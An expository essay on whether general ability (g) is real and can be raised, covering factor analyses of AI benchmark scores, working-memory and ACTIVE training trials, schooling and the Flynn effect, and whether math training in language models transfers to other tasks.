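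The strength of the general factor can also depend on the group tested. *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) reports that Charles Spearman, who discovered *g*, found an average correlation between tests of 0.78 in a low-ability group and 0.47 in one of normal ability. Researchers still dispute the reason, but one explanation is that scores varied less in the abler groups, which left less for *g* to explain. Hernández-Orallo found no such decline among the abler programs in a 2015 competition between game-playing programs.

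A factor that describes differences between people need not correspond to a single thing inside each person. If a town has one school that teaches both French and swimming well and another that teaches both poorly, the two skills will correlate across the town's children, and factor analysis will produce a general factor. Teaching one child more French still will not make her swim faster, though moving her to the better school might improve both skills through separate lessons.

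In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes psychometric *g*, a statistical regularity in how test scores correlate, from psychological *g*, a capacity thought to cause those correlations. The evidence for the regularity is very strong, but whether the capacity exists is disputed. The answer affects what kind of improvement to expect.

### What *g* might be

On the traditional view, *g* is a real cause of test performance. Spearman thought of it as mental energy, while Jensen linked it to the speed or efficiency of the brain. If they were right, anything that strengthens *g* should raise scores on every test in proportion to the test's *g* loading. Practising one test would improve only the abilities specific to that test, so scores on the others would not change.

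In 2006, Han van der Maas and others proposed a different explanation, called *mutualism*, in which a child's abilities start out unrelated but help each other grow. A larger vocabulary, for instance, makes it easier to follow an arithmetic lesson.

In a simplified version with two abilities, each ability ends up at its own limit plus half the level of the other. If the limits vary equally and are uncorrelated, the final levels will still correlate at 0.8. A child's test results would therefore look as if they reflected a general ability, even though she has none.

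Mutualism gives more reason for optimism about training than the traditional view does. In this example, raising the limit for vocabulary by one unit eventually raises vocabulary by 1.33 units and arithmetic by 0.67. The benefit takes time to spread, so it could fail to show up on a test given immediately after the training. A boost that leaves the limit unchanged would fade.

*Process overlap theory*, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, holds that every test requires several mental processes. Some, such as controlling attention, are used in many kinds of test, while others are used only in verbal tests or only in spatial ones. The widely used processes act as bottlenecks. Someone who loses track of a problem halfway through will get it wrong however good her vocabulary is. Tests correlate because they share processes, even if no one process is common to all of them,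 and *g* is a summary of the results, like a share price index.

If so, training could not raise *g* directly, but better control of attention would improve scores on many tests. The gains would be largest on tests where poor control of attention had most limited the person's scores, and they need not match the tests' *g* loadings exactly.

These theories change how to interpret the statistical methods, which test whether gains are proportional to the loadings. The traditional view of a single common cause predicts that pattern, but under mutualism or process overlap, a broad improvement can depart from it. A mismatch is therefore good evidence against a rise in a single common cause, but weaker evidence against a broad improvement. An evaluator who cares only about breadth can check how many different held-out tests improved, and by how much.

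### Two meanings of "more general"

People also use "more general" for two kinds of improvement. Suppose an agent scores 30, 60, 80 and 80 on four tasks. One change raises the lowest score to 70 and leaves the others unchanged. Another raises all four scores by 10. Both add 10 points to the average.

The change that repairs the weak area makes the agent's scores more even, narrowing the gap between best and worst from 50 points to 20, but it is a specific gain because only one task improved. The change that raises every score is a general gain, though it leaves the scores as uneven as before. A developer who claims that a system has become "more general" should say which of these happened.

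Fixing a weakness can matter more than the change in an agent's average score suggests, because many jobs require several skills at once. An assistant that writes well but cannot read a calendar is of little use for arranging meetings. But improvement in many areas, rather than just one, is better evidence that something common to them has changed.

### A measure of generality for one agent

Hernández-Orallo points out that an agent can beat its rivals on average, even on a large task set, by specialising in a subset of the tasks. Its results on the other tasks need not improve.

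The variance of an agent's scores across tasks is a flawed measure of how general its ability is. In an example from Hernández-Orallo, one agent scores 3, 3, 2 and 3, and another scores 6, 6, 4 and 6. The second agent's variance is higher only because its scores are twice as large. If each task is either passed or failed, the variance depends entirely on the average and adds no information. Tasks also differ in difficulty, so even a very general agent should do better on some than on others.

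*I.G* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) defines generality in terms of task difficulty. A general agent succeeds at nearly all tasks up to some level of difficulty and fails at nearly all harder ones, whereas a specialist fails at some easy tasks and succeeds at some hard ones.

To calculate the measure, an evaluator plots the share of tasks that the agent can do reliably at each level of difficulty, h. *Capability* is the area under this curve. The evaluator also multiplies the height of the curve by h at every point and takes the area under the result, m. Then:

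Spread = √(2m − capability²)

Generality = 1 / spread

Suppose an agent can do every task up to difficulty 5 and none harder. Its capability is 5 and m is 12.5, so its spread is 0 and its generality is infinite. The table compares it with an uneven agent and two ways of improving it.

| Agent | Capability | m | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does everything up to 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite |
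| Does half the tasks at every level up to 10 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Does everything up to 6 | 6 | 18 | 0 | Infinite |
| Does everything up to 5, and a fifth of the tasks from 5 to 10 | 6 | 20 | 2 | 0.5 |

The last two agents both gained one unit of capability over the original, one by doing slightly harder tasks of every kind and the other by mastering hard tasks in one area. An average that gives equal weight to each level of difficulty would be the same for both agents, but the measure of generality differs between them.

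Generality needs to be reported with capability, because even an agent that can do only trivial tasks may have infinite generality. Generality also depends on the difficulty scale, and Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that switching to a logarithmic scale changes the areas. If difficulty is based on what people find hard, an AI system that fails at tasks people find easy will get a low generality score, perhaps more because it differs from people than because it is narrow.

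### Factor studies of AI models

Researchers have applied the factor model to AI by treating language models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. Early studies disagreed about how many factors there are. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and others found three in the results of 29 models on 27 tasks: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a single dominant factor across 591 models and 12 tests. They thought it reflected learned achievement more than the ability to solve new problems. In 2025, Aviya Maimon and colleagues reported eight factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks in *From Benchmarks to Skills*.

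The disagreement is partly about how to count factors, since the number depends on the rule as well as on the data (Zhu 2026, *One Capability or Many?*). Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule, which keeps any factor that explains more variance than a single average test. A more cautious rule, parallel analysis, keeps only factors that are larger than those in random data of the same shape. When Zhu applied parallel analysis to results that the company Artificial Analysis had published by July 2026, it kept one factor.

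Other recent studies have also found a dominant factor. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed open models' results on varied reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used earlier data from Artificial Analysis, and Krakauer compiled scores for well-known models released up to 2025.

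| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance for the leading factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | About 66% of the total |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the common variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% of the total |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of the total |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% of the total |

The shares are not strictly comparable. Common variance is the variance that all the extracted factors explain together, so it excludes variance specific to one test. If a researcher extracts only one factor, that factor automatically explains 100% of the common variance. Even so, the leading factor explains a larger share than *g* usually does in people, where Krakauer puts it at 40% to 60% of the total variance.

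The number of models can also exaggerate the amount of evidence. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Cartography* that many entries on the leaderboard of open models are modified copies of a few originals. They compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 models from the leaderboard. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark predicted held-out answers best, but only slightly. Its average error was 0.21, compared with 0.23 for a general factor alone and 0.22 for unrelated benchmark factors.

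Several studies have found other factors besides the general one. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reports that two numbers per model best predicted missing scores in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. The main number correlated positively with 131 of the benchmarks. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analysed the answers of 5,055 models to 858 questions and found separate factors for common sense and for resisting popular misconceptions.

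To test whether such extra factors are useful, Zhu predicted models' scores on tests of economically valuable work from their scores on other benchmarks. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The extra factors helped only with linear prediction methods, which were also the most accurate.

Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened as developers have begun to specialise. The factor explained 92% of the variance on five benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 77% among those released in the next six months, and 64% among later releases, which were compared on four benchmarks. But the first two figures are each based on only seven models, and the third on four. Correlations can also weaken without any specialisation when models score near the maximum on a benchmark.

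Krakauer also reports that the benchmarks correlate negatively once the general factor is removed, and infers that models trade one skill for another. Most of the negative correlation is probably an arithmetic result of removing the factor. The factor gave almost equal weight to all five benchmarks, so removing it leaves remainders that add up to about zero for each model. A model that is above zero on one benchmark must therefore be below zero on others. With five benchmarks and remainders of similar size, the correlations have to average about −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24.

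### Ability, scale or shared training

A single factor that explains most of the variation in AI models' scores need not be a general ability. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Epoch AI warns that comparing models released years apart inflates the correlations between scores on different tasks, because newer models do better on almost any task. Krakauer adds that models learn from much of the same internet text, and that developers work to improve results on known benchmarks.

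Researchers can test part of this explanation by subtracting the score that a model's release date would predict. When Krakauer did this, the leading factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, and every pair of benchmarks still correlated positively. In Zhu's data, it fell from 74.5% to 59.6% of the common variance. The 95% confidence interval for that change ranges from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 33, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. A dominant factor remained in both studies.

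Kearns argues that the factor is largely a proxy for model size, the number of adjustable values in the network. Subtracting the effect of size reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. He then built a statistical model that included size and corrected the scores for guessing. Its two largest factors explained 41% and 36% of the common variance, so no single factor dominated.

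His own results cast doubt on that conclusion. When he used the corrected scores but left out size, the split was almost the same, at 41% and 37%. The dominant factor therefore seems to have broken up because he corrected the scores rather than because he included size. The remaining correlation of 0.48 is also about as high as the average correlation between human mental tests.

If larger models score higher because size gives them more ability, subtracting the effect of size removes some of that ability too. Zhu makes the same point about release dates, since newer models benefit from real advances in data and training. Adjusting for size or release date shows whether models of similar size or age still differ in a general way, but it cannot rule out that the differences it removed were also differences in ability.

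Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for the common factor, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

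Epoch AI's analysis found a leading component that accounted for about half the variance and a second that was barely distinguishable from chance. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on the second component, which gave positive weight to operating computers and negative weight to vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and computer use and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a result.

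The same ambiguity affects claims about a single new model. If its scores rise in the proportions that the common factor predicts, an evaluator can conclude that the improvement is broad over those benchmarks, but not that one underlying ability has improved. Epoch AI suggests checking whether the model's scores also follow the factor on an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into training data. Such a benchmark is hard to find, because outsiders do not know what the models were trained on and so cannot tell what would be unusual for them.

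## Whether training, schooling and rising test scores make people more intelligent

Comparisons between AI models cannot show what made one model better than another, but with people, researchers can train one group, withhold the training from another, and see which scores rise. Psychologists have run many such experiments with mental exercises, and have also studied the effect of extra schooling and the rise in test scores from one generation to the next.

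Training, schooling and the causes of rising test scores could each produce a specific gain, a general gain on *g*, or a broad gain that is not on *g*. A gain on *g* raises scores on many tests, roughly in proportion to their *g* loadings. A broad gain that is not on *g* also raises scores on many tests, but not in that pattern.

### What a sound experiment needs

People usually score higher the second time they take a mental test, even if nobody has taught them anything in between. *Retesting in Selection* (John Hausknecht and colleagues, 2007) combined 107 samples and found an average gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation, or 4 IQ points. The gain was nearly twice as large when people retook the identical test as when they took a different version.

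An untrained control group shows how much people would have gained anyway. In *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* (Thompson, Waskom and colleagues, 2013), a group that practised a memory task for a month gained 1.6 points in vocabulary, on a scale with a standard deviation of 3. An untrained group gained 1.7 points, so the gain cannot be credited to the memory practice. The second vocabulary test came from a different test battery and may have been easier.

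People who know they are in training may expect to improve and try harder, so a control group that does nothing is not enough to show that the training itself works. To test this effect, Cyrus Foroughi and colleagues recruited two groups for *Placebo effects in cognitive training* (2016), one with a flyer that promised mental enhancement and the other with a flyer that only offered course credit. After both groups did the same hour of memory training, the first group's reasoning scores rose by the equivalent of 5 to 10 IQ points, while the second group's did not rise. The people who answered the two flyers may have differed from the start, but an hour of training is very unlikely to have caused such a gain by itself.

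Researchers therefore also use an *active control group*, which practises an equally demanding task that should not improve the ability in question. In *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training*, Redick, Shipstead and colleagues (2013) had this group search for a letter F among a growing number of Es and Ts. They chose this task because earlier studies of more than 500 people had found no relation between visual search and working memory. The training and active control groups later reported similar effort and enjoyment.

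Testing each ability in several ways helps distinguish a gain in the ability from a trick that works on one test. Redick and colleagues used 17 tests, including eight of *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve new problems without learned knowledge. The others covered working memory, multitasking, acquired knowledge, and speed. In their data, the two versions of Raven's matrices, a set of visual puzzles, had *g* loadings of about 0.7, while comparing strings of letters had a loading of about 0.2. If training had raised *g*, the gain should have been over three times as large on the puzzles as on the letter comparisons. The tests must also be held out from training, and only a follow-up some months later can show whether a gain lasts.

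### The dispute over working-memory training

*Working memory* is the ability to hold information in mind while using it. People with more of it tend to have higher fluid intelligence, and the two share about half their variance. Many psychologists therefore hoped that improving working memory would improve reasoning.

Susanne Jaeggi, Martin Buschkuehl and colleagues reported in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008) that training working memory improved fluid intelligence. Their training task was the *dual n-back*. Every three seconds, the person hears a letter and sees a square in one of eight positions, and must press a key if either matches the one from n steps earlier. If n is 2 and the letters are B, H, B, the third letter is a match. The program raises n when the person does well and lowers it after too many errors.

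Jaeggi and colleagues had four groups train for about 25 minutes a day, for 8, 12, 17 or 19 days, and each group had its own untrained control group. According to *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (2023), training accounted for 7% of the variance in later intelligence scores. Jaeggi and colleagues reported that more training produced larger gains.

In *Can intelligence be increased by training on a task of working memory?* (2009), David Moody objected to how Jaeggi and colleagues had tested intelligence. Three of the four groups took the BOMAT, a puzzle test with 29 questions in order of difficulty and a normal time limit of 45 minutes. Jaeggi and colleagues had cut the limit to 10 minutes, and most people answered fewer than 14 questions correctly. Moody argued that this had turned a reasoning test into a test of speed on easy questions. He also pointed out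 that remembering a square's position in a grid is good practice for puzzles made of grids.

The short time limit cannot explain why the trained groups did better than the controls, who had the same limit, but it does affect what their higher scores measure. Jaeggi and colleagues had defended the limit by citing a correlation of 0.95 between scores on timed and untimed tests. Moody traced this figure to another paper's footnote about unpublished research from 40 years earlier. That research used a different test and reduced the time by no more than half.

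After corresponding with Jaeggi, Redick and colleagues also found that the 19-day groups had actually had 20 minutes for the test, and that the 8-day groups had taken Raven's matrices instead. So the apparent effect of longer training came from comparing people who had taken different tests under different time limits. The 8-day and 12-day groups had not gained significantly more than their controls, and some groups had as few as seven people.

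Redick and Thompson each tried to repeat the result with a better design. Redick and colleagues compared 24 people who did 20 sessions of dual n-back with 29 who did visual search and 20 who did not train. Both trained groups became much better at their own tasks, but neither gained significantly more than the untrained group on any of the 17 tests. Even so, 10 of 23 people in the dual n-back group said the study had changed how they carried out daily activities, compared with 5 of 49 in the other groups.

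Thompson and colleagues had 20 people train on dual n-back, 19 train on tracking moving dots, and 19 do no training. The dual n-back group's average n rose from 3.2 to 5.1, but its average score on Raven's matrices was 13.3 out of 17 before training and 13.2 afterwards. Getting better at dual n-back did not improve Raven's scores, even though people who were better at dual n-back before training had also scored higher on Raven's, with a correlation of 0.50. Among the 21 trained people who came back after about six months, the gains on the practised tasks had lasted.

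These trials are good evidence against a large effect, but they could have missed a small one. Redick and colleagues estimated that they had a more than 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, which looks optimistic. With groups of 24 and 29, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in gains on a single test extends about half a standard deviation in either direction, so the trial would miss a true difference of that size about half the time.

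*Putting brain training to the test* (Adrian Owen and colleagues, 2010) reported a much larger online trial, with 11,430 viewers of a BBC science programme. One group practised reasoning and planning, another practised memory, attention and arithmetic, and a control group looked up answers to obscure questions. After six weeks, everyone had improved at what they had practised, but the trained groups had no meaningful advantage over the control group on four unpractised tests. The main weakness was that the minimum training was only ten minutes three times a week, or about three hours in total, compared with at least ten hours in Redick's trial.

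*Meta-analyses*, which combine the results of many trials, can detect smaller effects. In a review that Redick and colleagues cite, Monica Melby-Lervåg and Charles Hulme found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations on tests of nonverbal ability. The gain was 0.38 in the 12 comparisons with an untreated control group and zero in the ten with an active control group.

Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme reviewed 87 publications with 145 comparisons in *Working memory training does not improve performance on measures of intelligence* (2016). Training reliably improved performance on other working-memory tests immediately afterwards. Compared with active controls, it did not convincingly improve nonverbal ability, verbal ability, reading or arithmetic. If gains in working memory caused gains in these other abilities, trials with larger working-memory gains should have had larger gains in them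 too, but they did not.

Defenders of the training have a reasonable reply. *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2014), by Au, Sheehan and colleagues, including Jaeggi, combined 20 studies of n-back training and found an average gain of 0.24 standard deviations in fluid intelligence, or 3 to 4 IQ points. Active control groups improved no more than untreated ones. If expectation were producing the gains, the active groups should have benefited too. A later trial by Jaeggi's group used an active control group that learned trivia. Scientific American's *New Cognitive Training Study Takes on the Critics* describes gains in visual reasoning even among people whose memory training had no visual element, which answers Moody's point about grids.

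Melby-Lervåg and Hulme objected that this meta-analysis had left out eligible studies, according to Psychonomic Society's *Training of intelligence*, and that it ignored differences between the groups before training. The argument about expectation is good but not decisive, because answering trivia questions does not lead people to expect better reasoning the way memory training does. The average of 0.24 is also about what people gain from taking a test twice, so small flaws in the studies could account for it.

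Most later trials have found the same pattern as Redick's. *Working Memory Training May Increase Working Memory Capacity but Not Fluid Intelligence* (Harrison, Shipstead and colleagues) found that training improved performance on similar memory tasks with new materials, but not fluid intelligence. *Dual N-Back Working Memory Training in Healthy Adults* (Lawlor-Savage and Goghari, 2016) found no benefit in 57 adults aged 30 to 60, and *Working memory training in healthy young adults* (Clark, Lawlor-Savage and Goghari, 2017) found none compared with either kind of control group. *Training Working Memory for Two Years* (Watrin and colleagues, 2022) addresses the possibility that the training was too short. In that study, 112 teenagers practised a variety of memory tasks every two weeks for two years. They improved greatly at those tasks, but their fluid intelligence rose no more than that of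 113 classmates who had not practised.

The evidence on young children is less settled. Żelechowska, Sarzyńska and Nęcka (2017) studied 69 children aged 8 to 10 and reported the result in their title, *Working Memory Training for Schoolchildren Improves Working Memory, with No Transfer Effects*. But Eva Berger and colleagues (2025) found wider benefits in *The Impact of Working Memory Training on Children's Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills*, a study of 572 German first-graders. Some of the children did five weeks of working memory training in class while others had ordinary lessons. The trained children later did better at geometry, reading and Raven's matrices, and three to four years afterwards they were 16 percentage points more likely to enter the academic track of secondary school. This study is the best evidence for far transfer, and other researchers should try to repeat it.

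In adults, training mostly improves the practised task, with some improvement on similar tasks. The gain on the practised task is large and lasting, as it was for S.F.'s digit span.

### Training in old age: the ACTIVE trial

The largest trial of mental training in older people is ACTIVE, which recruited 2,802 Americans aged 65 or over in 1998 and 1999. Researchers randomly assigned them to training in memory, reasoning or speed, or to a control group that received no training. The memory group learned techniques for remembering lists and stories. The reasoning group practised finding the pattern in a series. The speed group practised spotting objects that appeared on a screen for shorter and shorter times. Each programme had up to ten sessions of about an hour, and some people received up to eight booster sessions over the next three years.

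In the ACTIVE tests, people improved only at the ability they had practised, which fits the verdict on working memory. Immediately after training, 87% of the speed group, 74% of the reasoning group and 26% of the memory group had reliably improved at their own ability. The speed and reasoning groups were still ahead on theirs ten years later, which is remarkable after so little training. *Novel Findings Two Decades Following Cognitive Training* (Gross, Rebok and Boot, 2019) acknowledges that training of this kind usually fails to transfer to untrained abilities or to everyday functioning.

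After ten years, people in all three trained groups reported less decline in daily activities than the control group, according to *Alzheimer’s disease prevention*. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants rated themselves and the control group had received no attention. The memory group reported this benefit even though its advantage on memory tests had disappeared by then.

Dementia is a separate outcome from intelligence, since training could protect health without raising intelligence, or the reverse. After ten years, the rate of dementia was 29% lower in the speed group than in the control group. *A Workshop on Cognitive Aging and Impairment in the 9/11-Exposed Population* reports a 95% confidence interval from a 50% reduction to a 0.2% reduction, so the result was only just statistically significant.

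Coe, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years*, followed 2,021 of the participants through American health-insurance records. By the end, 49% of the control group had been diagnosed with dementia. None of the three trained groups as a whole had a significantly lower rate. Within the speed group, people who had done booster sessions had a rate 25% lower than the control group's (95% confidence interval: 5% to 41% lower), while those without boosters had a rate 1% higher. NIH, the American agency that funded the study, made the 25% the main figure in its announcement, *Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* (2026).

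That comparison has two weaknesses. First, only people who had completed at least eight of the first ten sessions could receive boosters, while the control group had no such requirement, so the booster group may have been healthier or more conscientious from the start. Second, dividing each of the three trained groups in two gives six comparisons with the control group. The interval implies a p-value of about 0.02, which would not be significant after a standard correction for that many comparisons. The plan that Coe and colleagues registered in advance did not mention boosters. They describe the omission as an oversight, since boosters had been part of the trial from the beginning.

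Comparing only the eligible people is fairer, because the researchers chose at random which of them would get boosters. Within the speed group, those chosen had a rate 19% lower than those not chosen, with an interval from 34% lower to no difference. The result is promising for a cheap and harmless treatment, but it needs confirmation, and it is not evidence that anyone became more intelligent.

### Schooling

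School is a much larger intervention than any training programme, lasting thousands of hours and covering many subjects. Its effect is hard to isolate because children with higher scores tend to stay in school longer. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) combined 42 data sets, covering more than 600,000 people, from studies that tried to address this problem in one of three ways.

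| Comparison | Gain in IQ points per extra year |
|---|---|
| People with the same earlier test score but different amounts of schooling | 1.2 |
| People who went to school before and after a change in the law on schooling | 2.1 |
| Children of nearly the same age on either side of the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 |

In the first comparison, the effect of schooling may still be mixed with the effects of ambition or family support, which an early test score does not capture. Changes in the law avoid this problem because pupils do not choose them. For example, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine at different times in different places. In *Schooling in adolescence raises IQ scores*, Christian Brinch and Taryn Galloway (2012) used the conscription tests of 19-year-old men to estimate a gain of 3.7 IQ points for each extra year of schooling.

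The largest effects come from the studies of cut-off dates, perhaps because they test children who are still in school, and some of that gain may fade. But Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found benefits across the lifespan and for every broad kind of ability they examined. They left open whether the gains add up over many years. No study has tested whether 12 years of school, at 3 points a year, would add 36 points.

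Retesting cannot explain these results, but schools teach some of the material that intelligence tests cover. *The Effect of Schooling on Cognitive Skills* (Magnus Carlsson and colleagues, 2015) measured gains in this knowledge separately from gains in reasoning. Swedish 18-year-olds took conscription tests on dates that were effectively random, so some had spent more days in school than others. Ten extra school days raised scores on vocabulary and technical knowledge by about 1% of a standard deviation, which would be almost 3 IQ points over a school year of 180 days. Scores on logic and spatial tests did not rise with days in school. This conflicts with Ritchie and Tucker-Drob's finding that schooling improves a broad range of abilities, though teenagers near the end of school may gain less in reasoning than young children do.

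In *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?*, Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary (2015) tested directly whether the gain was in *g*. They used data from 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and ten varied tests at about 70. They compared three models of how schooling was linked to the later scores, all taking account of the score at 11. In the first, schooling was linked only to *g*, which should be enough to explain better-educated people's higher scores on individual tests if schooling raises *g*. In the second, it was linked only to particular tests, as expected if it teaches particular skills. The third allowed both kinds of link. The model with links only to particular tests fitted best.

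An earlier study by the same group, *Education Is Associated With Higher Later Life IQ Scores, but Not With Faster Cognitive Processing Speed* (2013), supports this. People with more education tended to have higher IQ scores in old age, but they did not tend to respond faster on simple tasks. People who attribute *g* to the speed or efficiency of the brain would have expected both.

The evidence best supports the view that schooling improves a broad range of abilities without raising *g*. The evidence for a broad gain is strong, but the evidence that *g* doesn't rise depends heavily on one group of people born in 1936, who were not randomly assigned different amounts of schooling. If abilities help each other grow, as mutualism holds, such a gain could still be a general improvement in a person's abilities.

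### The rise in scores across generations

Publishers of IQ tests have to reset the average score to 100 periodically because people keep doing better. People who take both an old and a new edition of a test usually score higher against the old edition's standards. James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, collected such comparisons in *The Mean IQ of Americans* (1984) and calculated that Americans had gained nearly 14 points between 1932 and 1978, or 3 points a decade. Psychologists now call this rise the *Flynn effect*.

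*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek, 2015) combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries and found that IQ scores rose by about 3 points a decade. Scores on tests of fluid intelligence, such as visual puzzles, rose by about 4 points a decade, and scores on tests of acquired knowledge rose by about 2. Schools teach knowledge much more directly than they teach visual puzzles, so extra schooling is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

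The rise in test scores has slowed or reversed in several countries. Among Norwegian conscripts, scores peaked for men born in the mid-1970s and then declined. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018) found the same rise and fall between brothers in the same families, so neither immigration nor differences in which families have more children can explain it. *Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample* (Dworak and colleagues, 2023) examined almost 400,000 adults who took an online test between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell on visual puzzles, verbal reasoning, and letter and number series, but rose on mentally rotating objects. The Norwegian evidence is stronger because the kinds of people who choose to take an online test may have changed over those years.

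The Flynn effect suggests that IQ points don't always mean the same thing. At 3 points a decade, the average person a century ago would score about 70 by today's standards, close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability. Yet those people ran farms, businesses and governments.

In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (2004), Jelte Wicherts and colleagues compared earlier and later groups in five data sets from the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia to check whether the tests still measured the same abilities in the same way. Measurement invariance failed in all five. Some parts of the tests had become easier relative to others, so a rise in the common factors could not account for all the gains.

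Test scores could rise if people became more used to taking tests, more willing to guess, or more practised at one kind of question. The underlying abilities may have risen as well, but the change in total scores does not show by how much.

Flynn's explanation changed. In *Massive IQ Gains in 14 Nations* (1987), he pointed out that the Dutch had gained about 20 points in 30 years without any sign of the many more geniuses this would imply, and concluded that the tests measured something only weakly linked to intelligence. By *What Is Intelligence?* (2007), he thought people really had improved, but in certain habits of thought. American children had gained about 24 points between 1947 and 2002 on a test that asks how two things are alike, but an average of only about 3 on tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and general information.

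Flynn gave the example of a test question that asks what dogs and rabbits have in common. Someone in 1900 might have answered that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, but the test's correct answer is that both are mammals. Flynn argued that the first answer is not stupid and comes from people who cared more about using things than classifying them. Science, schooling and modern jobs then taught their descendants to sort things into abstract categories and reason about hypothetical cases.

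He used the decathlon to explain how correlated abilities could rise separately. Athletes who are good at one event tend to be good at the others, so a general athletic factor would emerge from their results. But if the public became obsessed with the 100 metres and everyone trained for it, sprint times could improve greatly while discus results stayed the same.

The Flynn effect is therefore also best described as a broad gain that is mostly not on *g*. Scores have risen even on tests that nobody deliberately teaches, so the gains are broader than those from memory training. But they are too uneven to be a rise in a single common ability.

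### What gains outside *g* are worth

A skill can be very useful even if its *g* loading is low. In *Cognitive Training Decreases Motor Vehicle Collision Involvement of Older Drivers* (2010), Karlene Ball and colleagues followed 908 drivers from the ACTIVE trial for about six years. Those given speed or reasoning training caused about half as many crashes per person as the control group. Most people would value that more than a better score on matrix puzzles. If the result holds up, a gain in a specific skill was enough to reduce crashes.

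Broad gains outside *g* can matter even more. People who have learned to reason about hypothetical cases can follow a legal argument or a medical trial, whether or not their *g* has risen. Flynn thought that such habits had also changed moral debate, because people must be willing to imagine themselves in someone else's position to be persuaded by an argument from fairness.

A point gained by training can't be assumed to bring the same benefits as a point of difference between two people. Adults who differ by 15 IQ points also tend to differ in income and health, partly because they differ in many abilities at once. A course that raises scores by 15 points on one kind of puzzle leaves most of those other differences in place. Its value has to be judged by measuring the outcomes people care about, as Ball and colleagues did with crashes, not by converting points into money or years of life.

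## Whether gains in AI systems carry over to tasks they were not trained on

Adults who practise one mental task usually get better at that task and little else. Training can change an AI system far more than a month of mental exercises changes a person, so the gains might carry over to more tasks. Training can also damage abilities the system already had.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, observed that a new version of a single-purpose program is better if it makes fewer errors, or does the same work in less time or with less memory. Improvement is harder to recognise in a general-purpose program because a change that helps with one job may harm another, so calling the program improved requires a rule for weighing the gains against the losses.

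Yampolskiy suggested using IQ tests adapted for machines and strongly correlated with *g*. But an agent that changes itself to do well on such a test can raise its score without improving generally, as S.F. did with digit span. It is safer to test each version on many kinds of task, including some that the change was not meant to help, and to report losses as well as gains.

### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

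Developers often train language models on mathematics because a computer can check the answers. They hope that a model that reasons better about mathematics will also reason better in general. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 publicly available models and found that, for most of those that did well at mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other subjects.

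Those models differed in many ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same set of mathematics problems. They trained the first by *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to reproduce worked examples, in this case correct solutions from a larger model. They trained the second by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct final answers.

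| Test | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Answering questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

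Judged on mathematics and science alone, the two copies look almost equally good. But the other tests show that supervised fine-tuning made the model much worse at following instructions and somewhat worse at programming, while reinforcement learning harmed neither.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) offers an explanation for why reinforcement learning preserves a model's existing abilities better than supervised fine-tuning does. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, so it tends to settle on a solution close to how the model already behaves. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to match somebody else's text, however different that is from its own. The paper measured how far each kind of training shifted the model's probabilities on the new task, and found that the size of this shift determined how much the model forgot. This doesn't explain why training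 on mathematics would add new abilities.

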